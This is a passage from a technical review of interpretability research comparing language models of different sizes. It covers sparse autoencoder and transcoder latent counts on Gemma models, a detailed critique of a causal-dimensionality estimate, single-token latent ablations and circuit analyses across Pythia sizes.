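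Two models with the same number of features could therefore need very different numbers of latents if their curved features had different shapes. This could also explain the GPT-4 result, but it is uncertain whether real SAEs behave this way. The circle had a constant radius, so the feature always had the same strength. When Michaud and colleagues let the strength vary, which they consider more realistic, the SAEs used only about two latents per dimension of the feature, or about four for a circle, and the loss stopped improving.

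Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of the problem in the SAEs that Lieberum and colleagues had trained on Gemma-2-2B. If many latents were dividing up one surface, each should point in almost the same direction as its nearest neighbour, but few did. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one SAE they examined more closely, those neighbours were dead. An SAE for an image classifier had many more close pairs, though some could just be duplicates.

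Michaud and colleagues' estimate of α is less convincing. They found that the firing frequency of latents in these SAEs fell with rank as a power between −0.57 and −0.74, and took this to imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But their own formula gives the power as −(1+α), which would make α negative and put the SAEs in the harmless case. Latent frequencies also may not match feature frequencies. Overall, the evidence suggests that curved features don't use up most of a language-model dictionary, but Michaud and colleagues leave the question open.

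### Dictionaries of the same size on Gemma 3

Public collections of SAEs let researchers compare model sizes without training new SAEs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers five sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It offers the same dictionary sizes for each model, with about 16,000 or 262,000 latents at every layer and up to a million at four chosen depths. Because the developers chose these numbers, only differences in how the models use the latents can be informative.

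Matching L0 takes more care. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* gives L0 in bands of 10–20 for "small", 30–60 for "medium" and 90–150 for "big", so two SAEs with the same label can differ in L0 by up to a factor of two. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tested how well automatically written descriptions of latents hold up across languages, scripts and rewordings. It compared Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, using dictionaries of 16,384 latents and an L0 between 10 and 20, and found the same overall pattern in all three sizes. This finding is about how latents behave, so it doesn't show whether the models have the same number of features.

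Comparing feature counts across model families can be very misleading about the effect of size. A forum study, *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, found that about 1% of latents were active on a text in GPT-2 Small and 7% to 38% in Gemma 2 9B. But the models come from different families and their SAEs from different projects, so size may explain little of the gap.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, give numbers for four sizes within Gemma 3. They studied transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to imitate what an MLP does to its input, using a large dictionary of latents of which only a few are active at a time. Many latents turned out to be near copies of the MLP's own neurons, the units in its hidden layer. A latent counts as a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both have a cosine above a threshold,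 usually 0.6 or 0.7, with those of the same neuron. These are the shares of the dictionary that met this condition:

| Gemma 3 model | Whole model | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 3.6% | 5.9% |
| 4B | 7.2% | 8.9% |
| 12B | 10.7% | 15.6% |
| 27B | 17.7% | 37.1% |

The share of latents that match a neuron rose almost fivefold over the whole model and more than sixfold in late layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski's explanation is that larger models have more neurons while the dictionary stays the same size, so more of its latents can match a neuron even if each neuron's chance of being matched stays the same. This is simpler than supposing that larger models rely more on individual neurons. The share of neurons with a matching latent would be a fairer measure. In one layer of the 4B model, it rose from 78% with 32,000 latents to 93% with 256,000 and then levelled off, so it seems less sensitive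 to dictionary size once the dictionary is large enough.

They also tried a stricter way of counting. They trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer of the 4B model with different random starting weights, and counted the latents in one that had a close match in the other:

| Latents in dictionary | Latents that recur | Share of dictionary | Recurring latents that match a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
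| 32,000 | 9,800 | 31% | 7,600 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 9,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 10,500 |

The dictionary grew about 30-fold, while the number of recurring latents little more than doubled. The number of recurring latents is therefore much closer to a property of the model than the total number of latents is. It also levels off near 20,480, the number of neurons in the layer if positive and negative activations are counted separately. If it leveled off at twice the number of neurons in other model sizes too, a larger model would have more stable features because its developers gave it a larger MLP. Repeating the test on the 1B and 27B models would show whether this pattern holds.

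But the 22,000 may well be too low. In these transcoders, latents that did not match a neuron stayed fairly close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine of 0.48 in a dictionary of 262,000 latents. Two runs that start from different directions and hardly move will produce different latents, whatever the model contains. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a substantial number of recurring latents that did not match neurons when they used a different type of transcoder. The starting weights also affect how many latents resemble neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the input directions at the neurons' directions, the share of latents with a cosine above 0.5 to a neuron rose from 11% to 92% in the same layer of the same model.

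### Neurons that split

Unlike latents, neurons are part of the model and can be studied without a second network. In the best-known early study of how neurons change with model size, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues tested more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used simple classifiers that could read only a few neurons at a time. If a classifier detects French text from a single neuron, for example, that neuron may be dedicated to French.

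On average, larger models concentrated each feature in fewer neurons, but individual features changed in different ways. Some gained a dedicated neuron only in larger models. Others split, going from one neuron in a small model to several in a larger one, each for a narrower version of the feature. Still others changed little. A total count would hide these differences, since it could rise by ten because old features split or because the model learned new ones. These differences are also evidence against any single rule for how a model's features change with size.

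Later work gives a reason for caution about classifiers of this kind, since a neuron can correlate with a phrase without being dedicated to it. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether single neurons could each detect one of 1,500 two-word phrases. The best neurons scored 0.988 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the text that activated each chosen neuron most strongly contained the right phrase close to 0% of the time, compared with 75.6% for transcoder latents.

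Two neurons that each happen to correlate with a narrower version of a feature could likewise make the feature appear to have split. A larger model also has more neurons, so the best match will tend to score higher even if no neuron has become more specialized. A researcher can check for this by searching equally large random subsets of neurons in both models.

However, having more neurons can make a difference. Gemma 4 26B A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer has many alternative MLPs and uses only some of them on each token. Its neurons passed the stricter phrase test 20.1% of the time. This suggests that some of the specialization researchers associate with size comes from the number of neurons, which can differ a lot between models with similar parameter counts.

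### Models trained with a fixed list of concepts

Researchers can also set the number of features before training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built a library of more than 33,000 labelled concepts and used it for models of every size. They added a module just before the output layer that writes the hidden state as a sum of three parts: known concepts from the library, unknown concepts that the model learns without labels, and a remainder. Each part makes an exact, separate contribution to the score of every possible next token.

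An equal number of known concepts at every size is therefore a design decision, and it can't show how many features an ordinary model would learn. What Madsen and colleagues could test is whether larger models use the same vocabulary better. They trained two kinds of model over a thousandfold range of computing power. One kind predicted the next token, and the other, a diffusion model, filled in hidden tokens. They measured four things:

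- Concept loss: how badly the model detects which known concepts are present in a passage.
- Independence loss: how much the known and unknown parts overlap statistically.
- Concept contribution: the share of the output scores that comes from concepts rather than the remainder.
- Concept alignment: how well the tokens that a concept promotes fit its label, as rated from 1 to 5 by a language model.

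All four improved with computing power in both kinds of model. The fitted curves explained 49% to 75% of the variance, and a fit that treated parameters and training tokens separately explained 62% to 94%. In that second fit, the two losses improved mainly with parameters and alignment mainly with tokens, so a comparison of two model sizes would depend on how many tokens each had trained on.

Madsen and colleagues then used the smaller diffusion models to predict the results for Steerling-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters:

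| Metric | Better when | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | lower | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution | higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Concept alignment | higher | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

The paper emphasizes that the independence loss was better than the compute-based fit predicted. But it was much worse than predicted by the fit based on parameters and tokens, even though that fit had explained more of the variance in the smaller models. The trend is therefore more reliable than any forecast of how far it will continue.

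The fixed library also creates a confound. The concept module makes up about 89% of all parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only about 4% in Steerling-8B. The smallest models therefore have very little transformer to supply the module with information, and some of the improvement may come from correcting this imbalance. Width could contribute as well, because the same 33,000 directions have more room in a wider model. This may partly explain why the independence loss improved mainly with parameter count.

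Steerling-8B's concept contribution score of 0.876 includes the unknown concepts, which have no labels, so it does not mean that 88% of the output comes from the 33,000 concepts in the library. A larger model could score higher by relying more on unknown concepts, which would change the vocabulary of concepts it uses even though the library stayed the same.

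## Attribution scores in Gemma 2 at 2 and 9 billion parameters

Many latents in a large dictionary have little effect on the model's output, so some researchers count only those that do affect it. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) use such a count to argue that Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B have the same number of directions with a causal effect on the output. Few claims of invariance across model sizes are this explicit, and the paper gives enough numbers to check it.

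### Causal dimensionality

Moving a hidden state slightly in some directions changes the logits a lot, while moving it in others hardly changes them. The Jacobian, J, is the table of these sensitivities for one text, with a row for every token in the vocabulary and a column for every coordinate of the hidden state. Sarkar and Deka average the product JᵀJ over many texts to get a d × d matrix S, where d is the model's width. S determines the average squared change in the logits for a small step in a given direction, so its eigenvalues measure how strongly the output depends on each of d perpendicular directions.

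Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on. The causal dimensionality, κ, is the effective rank of S:

κ = exp(−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)).

The effective rank κ equals D when D directions have equal shares and the rest have none. Like the participation ratio, it is a soft count of directions, but small eigenvalues affect it more. In the earlier example of one dominant direction and 500 minor ones, the participation ratio is about 4 and the effective rank is about 45.

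κ suits comparisons of model sizes fairly well. Multiplying all the logits by the same number leaves the shares unchanged, so κ doesn't change if the logits simply grow with width. But κ can't exceed the width, and it depends on the layer and the texts as well as the model.

### The attribution score

Sarkar and Deka considered it too expensive to compute S exactly, since by their count this takes about 2,300 backward passes for every text. They used attribution patching on SAE latents instead. The score of latent i is

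score = average over texts of |f · ∂L/∂f|,

where f is the latent's activation and L measures how much the model's output has changed. Their L is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the next-token probabilities of the original run and an altered run. The derivative is the change in L per unit of activation. Multiplying it by f therefore estimates what would happen if someone removed the latent completely, provided that L changes in a straight line. A latent scores zero on any text where it is inactive, so the average reflects how often it is active as well as how much it matters when it is.

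*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) explains why KL divergence is an awkward choice for L. KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when the two distributions are identical, so its derivative at the unaltered run is zero and every latent would score zero. The published scores are not zero, so the derivative must come from another run, perhaps one in which the SAE's reconstruction replaces the hidden state. If so, the scores also depend on how accurately each SAE reconstructs its model's states, which may differ between the 2B and 9B models.

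To check the scores, Sarkar and Deka compared them with exact activation patching on 1,000 latents in Gemma-2-2B. The rank correlation was 0.838 overall and above 0.95 among the top 5%. However, the correlation with zero ablation, which sets a latent's activation to zero, was only 0.36. This is worrying because the formula is supposed to approximate the effect of removing a latent.

Sarkar and Deka call a latent causal if its score reaches a threshold. They estimate κ by counting the causal latents, arguing that this count should approach the number of sizeable eigenvalues of S as the dictionary grows. This requires that the latents eventually cover every direction that matters, that the scores rank them correctly, and that no latents are dead. But several latents can point in nearly the same direction and all pass the threshold, as they acknowledge in an appendix, so the count can exceed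 the number of directions.

Two of their experiments show that the count can be far from the number of directions. They trained SAEs on synthetic data with 50 known causal directions, and in 24 runs the method recovered none of them. They also replaced the encoder of a Gemma-2-2B SAE, the part that decides which latents are active, with a random one. The count rose from 328 to 3,040, more than the model's width of 2,304, although the model had not changed.

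### Seven dictionary sizes on Gemma-2-2B

The estimate of κ comes from SAEs that Lieberum and colleagues trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries from 16,384 to about a million latents. Sarkar and Deka ran the model on 200 texts from the Pile, each cut to at most 512 tokens. They set the threshold so that exactly the top 2% of latents passed in the smallest dictionary, and kept that threshold for the others. They then fitted a curve that levels off at κ:

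count = κ(1 − e^(−m/τ)),

where m is the dictionary size and τ controls how quickly the curve flattens. They fitted it only to the four largest dictionaries and got κ = 1,990 and τ = 881,000. The last column below gives the values of this curve:

| Latents in dictionary | Causal latents | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 328 | |
| 32,768 | 240 | |
| 65,536 | 171 | |
| 131,072 | 532 | 275 |
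| 262,144 | 488 | 512 |
| 524,288 | 763 | 892 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,427 | 1,385 |

The number of latents active on more than one token in 10,000 grew 15.6-fold from the smallest dictionary to the largest, from 15,973 to 249,566, but the number of causal latents grew only 4.35-fold. Sarkar and Deka take this gap as a sign that the larger dictionaries run out of causal directions to find.

The counts show little sign of levelling off. The last doubling of the dictionary raised the count by 87%, the largest rise of any doubling except the one after the low point of 171. At 131,072 latents, the fitted curve gives only about half the observed count. Four points and two free parameters can hardly establish a ceiling, so the paper's 95% interval for κ is wide, from 545 to 5,130. A second method gave an interval from 0 to 4,225. Both intervals include values that are impossible for a model with a width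 of 2,304.

Sarkar and Deka call the ratio of κ to width the robust result. It is 0.86 with this curve and 0.77 with another. But the width is a known constant, so dividing by it doesn't reduce the uncertainty, and the wider of the two ranges for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.23. Agreement between two curves fitted to the same few counts is weak evidence of how the estimate would change with different SAEs or texts.

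Feature splitting could also explain why the causal count grows slowly. The threshold here was 3.56 millionths. Suppose a latent scores 6 millionths, and a larger dictionary replaces it with two narrower latents that are each active half as often. Each would score about 3 millionths, so neither would pass, and the count would fall by one even though the model depends on the same direction as before. Sarkar and Deka give this explanation for the dip at 65,536 latents. Lieberum and colleagues found that most latents in Gemma-2-9B fire less often as the dictionary grows, so the same effect could lower the counts at every size.

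### What happens when L0 drifts

Those counts come from SAEs chosen to have the same L0 at every dictionary size. When Sarkar and Deka used the default SAEs, whose L0 varies, the count for the largest dictionary was 28,801 instead of 1,427. The causal count then grew 88-fold while the dictionary grew 64-fold, so the conclusion would have been the reverse. (The appendix with these numbers also describes a dip at 65,536 latents, but the values it lists rise throughout, and it lists six values for seven dictionaries.)

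Many more latents pass a fixed threshold when L0 rises, even if each active latent matters no more than before. This is because each score is an average over texts that includes a zero for every text where the latent is inactive. Suppose a latent contributes 10 millionths whenever it is active. If it is active on 30% of texts, its score is 3 millionths and it fails the threshold. If a higher L0 makes it active on 40%, its score is 4 millionths and it passes.

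This twentyfold difference arose within one layer of one model, so L0 has to match before anyone can attribute a difference in counts to model size. Sarkar and Deka report matching L0 across the 2B dictionaries, but they don't report matching it between the 2B and the 9B. Their largest dictionary may not be comparable with the others for other reasons. Lieberum and colleagues trained it on 16 billion tokens, compared with 4 billion for the smallest and 8 billion for the rest. They also left it out of the set they designed for comparing dictionary sizes, because they had used different sparsity penalties for it. Without that dictionary, the causal count grows 2.3-fold over a 32-fold range of dictionary sizes, and the curve loses the point that most constrains its ceiling.

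### The failed preregistered checks

Sarkar and Deka wrote down criteria for several checks before running them, and they report openly that three of them failed. One concerned the threshold. They had predicted that the causal count would grow less than tenfold across the dictionaries at four or more of five thresholds:

| Threshold, relative to the original | Growth in causal latents |
|---|---|
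| 0.1 | 21.4-fold |
| 0.3 | 12.3-fold |
| 1 | 4.35-fold |
| 3 | 3.1-fold |
| 10 | 4.4-fold |

Only three thresholds met the criterion. At the lowest, the causal count grew even faster than the number of active latents, so the gap between them disappeared. The authors reply that signal and noise can't be separated at such low thresholds. That may be so, but the 98th percentile was also an arbitrary choice, since the definition of κ gives no reason to prefer it. An appendix reports growth between 4.0-fold and 4.7-fold at all thresholds from a quarter to four times the original. This contradicts the 12.3-fold growth at 0.3.

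The other failures concern the SAEs. Across four types of SAE on Pythia-70M, the standard deviation of the causal counts was 44.5% of their mean, but the criterion was less than 20%. The correlation between how often a latent fires and whether it is causal was 0.24, but the criterion was more than 0.70, and the correlation was negative for three of the four types. The slower growth of the causal count recurred with each type, so that pattern is more reliable than the counts themselves. But the counts vary too much with the type of SAE to be a good estimate of a property of the model.

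### Why both models have 328 causal latents

To compare sizes, Sarkar and Deka used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, each halfway up its model. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, and the texts were again at most 512 tokens long. Both models had 328 causal latents, which they present in the abstract as evidence that κ is invariant.

The counts are equal because Sarkar and Deka set each model's threshold at the 98th percentile of its own scores. 2% of the latents therefore pass in each model, and 2% of 16,384 is 328. Random scores would also have given 328, so the null baseline for this comparison is a perfect match. The same rule gave 2,622 causal latents in Llama-3.1-8B and 1,311 in Pythia-410M, because the SAEs for those models had 131,072 and 65,536 latents.

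It also explains why the paper found κ to be constant across eight layers of Gemma-2-2B. Each layer had its own threshold, so each had 328 causal latents. The threshold was 20 times lower at layer 23 than at layer 1, so a researcher who used one fixed threshold would have found far fewer causal latents near the output.

Sarkar and Deka acknowledge in both the abstract and the results that the percentile rule forces the equality. They instead base their claim on the scores having the same distribution in both models, and they give three pieces of evidence for this.

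### Three comparisons of the score distributions

In the first comparison, Sarkar and Deka applied the 9B's threshold to the 2B's scores. If the 2B's scores had generally been much higher or lower, the count would have been far from 328. It was 336, a difference of 2.4%, which rules out a large difference between the two models in the score that marks off the top 2%. The procedure did not guarantee this result, but the result covers only one point of the distribution. It also concerns only the size of the effects, and two models could have equally large effects spread over different numbers of directions.

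When the threshold was then varied from one tenth to ten times its original value, the ratio of the two models' counts stayed between 0.95 and 1.00. This is the most informative of the three results because it rules out any substantial difference in the shape of the upper part of the distribution over a hundredfold range of scores. If one model had a few dominant latents and the other had many moderate ones, their counts would have diverged somewhere in that range.

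But the same shape also appears in models from different developers and with different widths. Sarkar and Deka plotted the count against the threshold for Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-410M, dividing each count by its value at the 98th percentile, and the three curves overlapped. The SAEs for Llama and Pythia were also of a different type from Gemma's, and were applied to MLP outputs rather than the residual stream. Sarkar and Deka say the comparison does not support any claim about the absolute value of κ across families. Because κ may well differ among these models, and the shape may just be typical of attribution scores in SAEs, finding it in both sizes of Gemma 2 is weak evidence that they have the same κ.

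The inert share, the proportion of active latents that are not causal, was 97.95% in the 2B and 97.93% in the 9B. Close agreement was almost guaranteed because both models have 328 causal latents by construction, so their inert shares can differ only if their numbers of active latents do. The 2B had 15,973 active latents, and the 9B's share implies about 15,850. Even if half of the 9B's latents had been dead, its inert share would have been 96.0%. The result therefore rules out a large difference in the number of dead latents, which is a property of the two SAEs.

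Sarkar and Deka make the same point about Pythia-410M. Its inert share was lower, at 95.23%, which they attribute to its SAE, where 58% of the latents were dead. They calculate that the share would have been 97.95% if the SAE had as many live latents as the Gemma SAE. This correction works for any model because it computes the share from two numbers that are now both fixed.

Together, the comparisons support invariance in the third of the five meanings, that the distributions have the same shape. The exchanged threshold also supports the claim that the scores are similar in size. The abstract claims invariance in a different meaning, that κ has the same value, and this needs different evidence.

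### The saturation argument

Sarkar and Deka also give a theoretical reason to expect an equal value. In its strongest form, their argument is that predicting the next token requires certain computations, such as finding the subject of a verb or recognising the language. The texts determine how many distinct computations are useful, and each requires the hidden state to influence the output in its own way. A model that is too small will lack some of these computations, but once a model is large enough to carry out all of them, extra parameters can only make them more accurate. Beyond that size, κ should depend on the diversity of the texts and no longer on the model.

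This resembles the data-manifold account, which also ties a dimension to the data, and it would explain why κ might stay constant even though width grows. Sarkar and Deka offer it as a conditional statement without a formal proof. The condition is doubtful because Gemma-2-9B predicts text better than Gemma-2-2B, perhaps partly by carrying out computations that the 2B lacks. In the toy models of Guo and colleagues, narrow networks left out the rarer features, and general text contains a lot of rare information.

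Their own estimate also fits badly with the argument that the texts set the limit. If κ is 1,990 in a model with a width of 2,304, the model uses nearly all the directions it has. We would expect this if width were the limit, and a wider model would then use more. The PCA counts in Pythia followed this pattern on natural text, staying close to the width at every size. An estimate well below the width would have been better evidence for the argument.

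The two explanations make different predictions for Gemma-2-9B:

| | Gemma-2-2B | 9B, if κ stays the same | 9B, if the ratio stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 2,304 | 3,584 | 3,584 |
| κ | 1,990 | 1,990 | about 3,100 |
| κ / width | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

Sarkar and Deka describe both κ and its ratio to width as stable properties of a layer, but at most one of them can be constant across these two models. A single dictionary size isn't enough to tell which, because the curve's ceiling depends on how the count changes as the dictionary grows, and the 9B has only one point, whose value was fixed in advance. They acknowledge that confirming equal values would require the full range of dictionaries on the 9B, which they estimate would take 24 to 48 hours on one A100, a data-centre GPU.

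That experiment would not require new SAEs, since Lieberum and colleagues released all seven dictionary sizes for layer 20 of the 9B. They also released SAEs with 131,072 latents for the middle of the 27B, so a researcher could compare three model sizes at that dictionary size. The 27B would be a useful addition because it was not trained by distillation. But more points of the same quality may not be enough to distinguish the two predictions, which differ by a factor of 1.56, because the interval for the 2B spans a factor of more than nine.

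### An unexplained gap between two runs

The thresholds are also inconsistent with the latent counts. In the experiment with seven dictionaries, the threshold for Gemma-2-2B was 3.563 millionths. In the comparison of sizes, the threshold for the 9B was 44.6 millionths, about 12.5 times as high. Applying the higher threshold to the 2B's scores should have left far fewer than 328 latents, but it left 336.

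Both results can be right only if the 2B model's scores were about 12 times higher in the size comparison than in the experiment with seven dictionaries. The two runs used the same model, layer, number of latents and stated limit of 512 tokens, so some other condition must have differed. Neither the paper nor Sarkar and Deka's results page, *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Layers* (2026), explains the difference.

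The threshold from the experiment with seven dictionaries looks inconsistent with the others. In the comparison of layers within Gemma-2-2B, thresholds ranged from 227 millionths at layer 1 down to 11.3 millionths at layer 23. A value near 44.6 millionths for layer 12 would fit between them, but the seven-dictionary experiment's 3.563 millionths is below even the value for layer 23. Two possible causes, both guesses, are a different choice of SAE and a difference in text length. The paper gives the length limit as 512 tokens in its main description but as 512 characters in an appendix on other models.

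The gap matters less for comparing the 2B with the 9B, if those two runs shared all their settings. If the unknown condition multiplied every score by the same factor, it would not affect the estimate of 1,990 either, because the percentile rule would adjust the threshold to match. But a condition that changed some scores more than others would affect both the counts and the fitted curve. The gap is also a reason for caution about the reported differences between the two models, the largest of which is 5%, because something unrecorded changed a single model's scores by a factor of 12.

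### Measuring the Jacobian directly

Researchers can avoid SAEs by computing the Jacobian directly. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) calculated exact Jacobians from the middle block to the last block in four models, including Gemma-2-2B and a Qwen model with a width of 5,120. They used 96 texts to compute 768 Jacobians per model. Only the final normalization and output matrix remain between the last block and the logits, so it seems feasible to compute κ as defined for both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, without a threshold or a fitted curve.

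Existing measurements of related quantities are far below 1,990. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) applied the same entropy formula to exact Jacobians of Llama-3.1-8B, which has a width of 4,096, and found an effective rank of about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all layers combined. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) measured Jacobians from a hidden layer to the logits and found effective ranks of 57 for a Llama model and 139 for a Qwen model. That study counted singular values above a set fraction of the largest, so its numbers are not on the same scale as κ.

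These results are compatible with an estimate of 1,990, because κ describes an average over texts. If the output depends on about seven directions for any one text, but on different ones for each, then 300 texts could together involve 2,100 directions. Ostrow and colleagues construct an extreme example from matrices that each have a few large singular values and many tiny ones, with the large values in different places. The singular values of their average are all equal. They average J rather than JᵀJ, but averaging JᵀJ has the same effect, and κ would then equal the full width.

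With sufficiently varied texts, κ could approach the width in a model of any size, so the ratio of κ to width would stay the same across sizes but κ would not. With a narrow set of texts, κ could be small and similar in both models. Anyone who computes κ directly should therefore increase the number and variety of texts until κ stops changing, or at least use the same texts for both sizes and report how κ depends on them.

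The number of relevant directions may also fall with model size. Ostrow and colleagues looked for directions whose effect on later layers is both large and consistent across texts and token positions. The effect and its consistency dropped off much faster from one direction to the next in Qwen3-14B than in the three smaller models, which suggests that the largest model concentrates such effects in fewer directions. But the four models belong to different families or releases, and Ostrow and colleagues did not study how this drop-off depends on size.

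### Removing latents in the same two models

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a more direct causal comparison of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, also using dictionaries of 16,384 latents. They studied latents that respond to a single word and its variants. They removed each one from the hidden state, reran the model, and recorded the change in that word's logit. As a control, they did the same with other latents of similar activation.

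Removing single-word latents lowered the word's logit significantly more than removing the controls did, at all 26 layers of the 2B and all 42 layers of the 9B. The effect tended to increase with depth in both models. These results are better evidence of a shared causal property than the count of 328, because they could have come out differently. The number of latents tested per layer was similar in the two models (51 to 157 in the 2B and 42 to 157 in the 9B), partly because another percentile rule limited the selection to at most the top 1%.

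Other measurements changed with size. After a latent was gone, the word often kept a similar rank among the model's candidate tokens at that layer, presumably because other latents carried the same information. Cho and colleagues count a word as recovered if its rank is no worse than twice what it was before, with some allowance for words near the top. The word recovered for 70.6% of the latents in the 2B and 62.1% in the 9B. Single-word latents were also rarer in the 9B. By a stricter definition based on activations, their number equaled 0.47% of one layer's dictionary in the 2B and 0.14% in the 9B, or roughly 77 and 23 latents. This does not show that the 9B itself represents fewer single words, because a larger model with the same number of latents may have to use more of them for other things.

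The choice of SAE mattered more than the difference in model size. On Gemma-3-1B, the recovery rate was 90.8% with one family of SAEs and 68.4% with another, a gap of 22 percentage points, compared with 8.5 points between the 2B and the 9B. With SAEs from a third project, on two models with 8 billion parameters, the rate was 96% to 98%. Cho and colleagues could not explain these gaps by the SAEs' activation function alone, and suspect other parts of the training recipe. They used one family of SAEs for both the 2B and the 9B, which helps that comparison, but the SAEs still had to be trained separately for each model.

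## Circuits, input attributions and training-data influence across sizes

Researchers can also compare model sizes without SAEs, by measuring the effects of attention heads, words in the prompt, or training texts. These comparisons show more agreement between sizes than counts of SAE latents do, but several of the results depend on how well each model performs the task.

### One algorithm in several sizes of Pythia

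Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints spread over the 300 billion tokens of training. They used four simple tasks:

- Indirect object identification. John and Mary go to a store and John gives someone a drink. The model should name Mary as the recipient.
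- Gendered pronouns. The model should refer back to Paul as "he".
- Greater-than. A war that began in 1732 should end in a later year.
- Subject–verb agreement. "The keys on the cabinet" should lead to "are", not "is".

To find a circuit, they scored each connection between two components with a form of attribution patching. They then kept the smallest set of high-scoring connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance when all other connections carried activations from a contrasting prompt, such as one in which Mary gives the drink.

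Earlier work on GPT-2 described how a model finds the recipient. Some heads detect that John has appeared twice. S-inhibition heads pass this on to name-mover heads, which attend to Mary and copy her name into the output. Tigges and colleagues also found copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of the repeated name. For each step, they divided the effect of disabling the expected heads by the effect of disabling every component that could influence that step. In models from 160M to 2.8B parameters, this ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. It stayed stable through training once the circuit had formed.

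This is good evidence that the same kinds of heads produce much of the effect at every size, as Trott's functional axis requires. But a ratio of 55% leaves almost half the effect to other components, and those could differ between sizes. There was at least one such difference, since the 160M model's circuit lacked the duplicate-token heads found in larger models. The tasks were also easy enough that every model except the 70M ended training with about the same performance. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which allow more algorithms, may show less agreement between sizes.

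### Heads that change and circuits that grow

Even within one model, the heads that performed a given function changed during training. In Pythia-160M, a head in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main successor head, which raises the score of "Friday" after "Thursday", lost that behaviour just as another head gained it. Performance on the tasks hardly changed.

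It is unclear whether roles are more stable in larger models. Tigges and colleagues found that the set of components in a circuit changed less over training in larger models. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports the opposite trend for induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Their roles were fixed in Pythia-14M, but in Pythia-160M some roles seemed to move from one head to another. That comparison covers only two very small models, and Tigges and colleagues found that the 70M and 160M models were the least stable in their study. Perhaps stability falls at first and then rises with size, but the two studies measured different things.

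Tigges and colleagues also report that larger models have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of components in the circuit was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for both indirect objects and subject–verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. With six Pythia sizes in this range, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant, and only the greater-than result clearly does.

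A larger circuit may also just reflect a larger number of components to choose from. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which a model sees a random sequence of words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to supply the next word. The last column below multiplies the share of connections in the circuit by the number in the model:

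| Model | Layers × heads per layer | Connections in model | Share in circuit | Connections in circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 × 8 | 1,324 | 32.9% | 440 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 × 12 | 11,467 | 12.2% | 1,400 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 × 16 | 80,581 | 4.3% | 3,500 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 × 8 | 10,009 | 9.4% | 940 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 × 16 | 80,581 | 2.6% | 2,100 |

The circuit is largest in the 410M model and smaller in the 1B model than in the 160M model. Its size follows the number of available connections much more closely than the parameter count. Both the number of connections in the circuit and their share of the available connections vary across models, and both depend on a pruning threshold that Bayat Makou and colleagues chose separately for each model. Moving to the next higher or lower threshold changed the circuit's size by a factor of two to three.

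Their main result is that circuits extracted from the same model differ mostly because the search algorithm can return any of several equally good sets of connections. They repeated the extraction with rare words, common words and several groups in between, drawing three fresh samples for each group, which gave 75 circuits in total. Circuits from the same model contained different connections, and those for rarer words were larger. But connections found only with one group of words also helped with the others, and in every model above 70M parameters, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

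If two extractions from one model can produce different connections, a similar difference between a small and a large model is not evidence of a different mechanism. The search settings also affect the results. In Qwen3-4B, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) found no sign that the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 played a role when only the last token was patched. When all 34 token positions were patched, the same MLPs were among the most important.

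### When and where previous-token heads form

Trott measured how much timing and position vary between training runs. Trott ran ten English stories through nine versions each of Pythia-14M, 70M, 160M and 410M, trained from different random starting weights. A head's score was the average share of attention that each token gave to the token just before it. Trott tracked each model's highest score through training.

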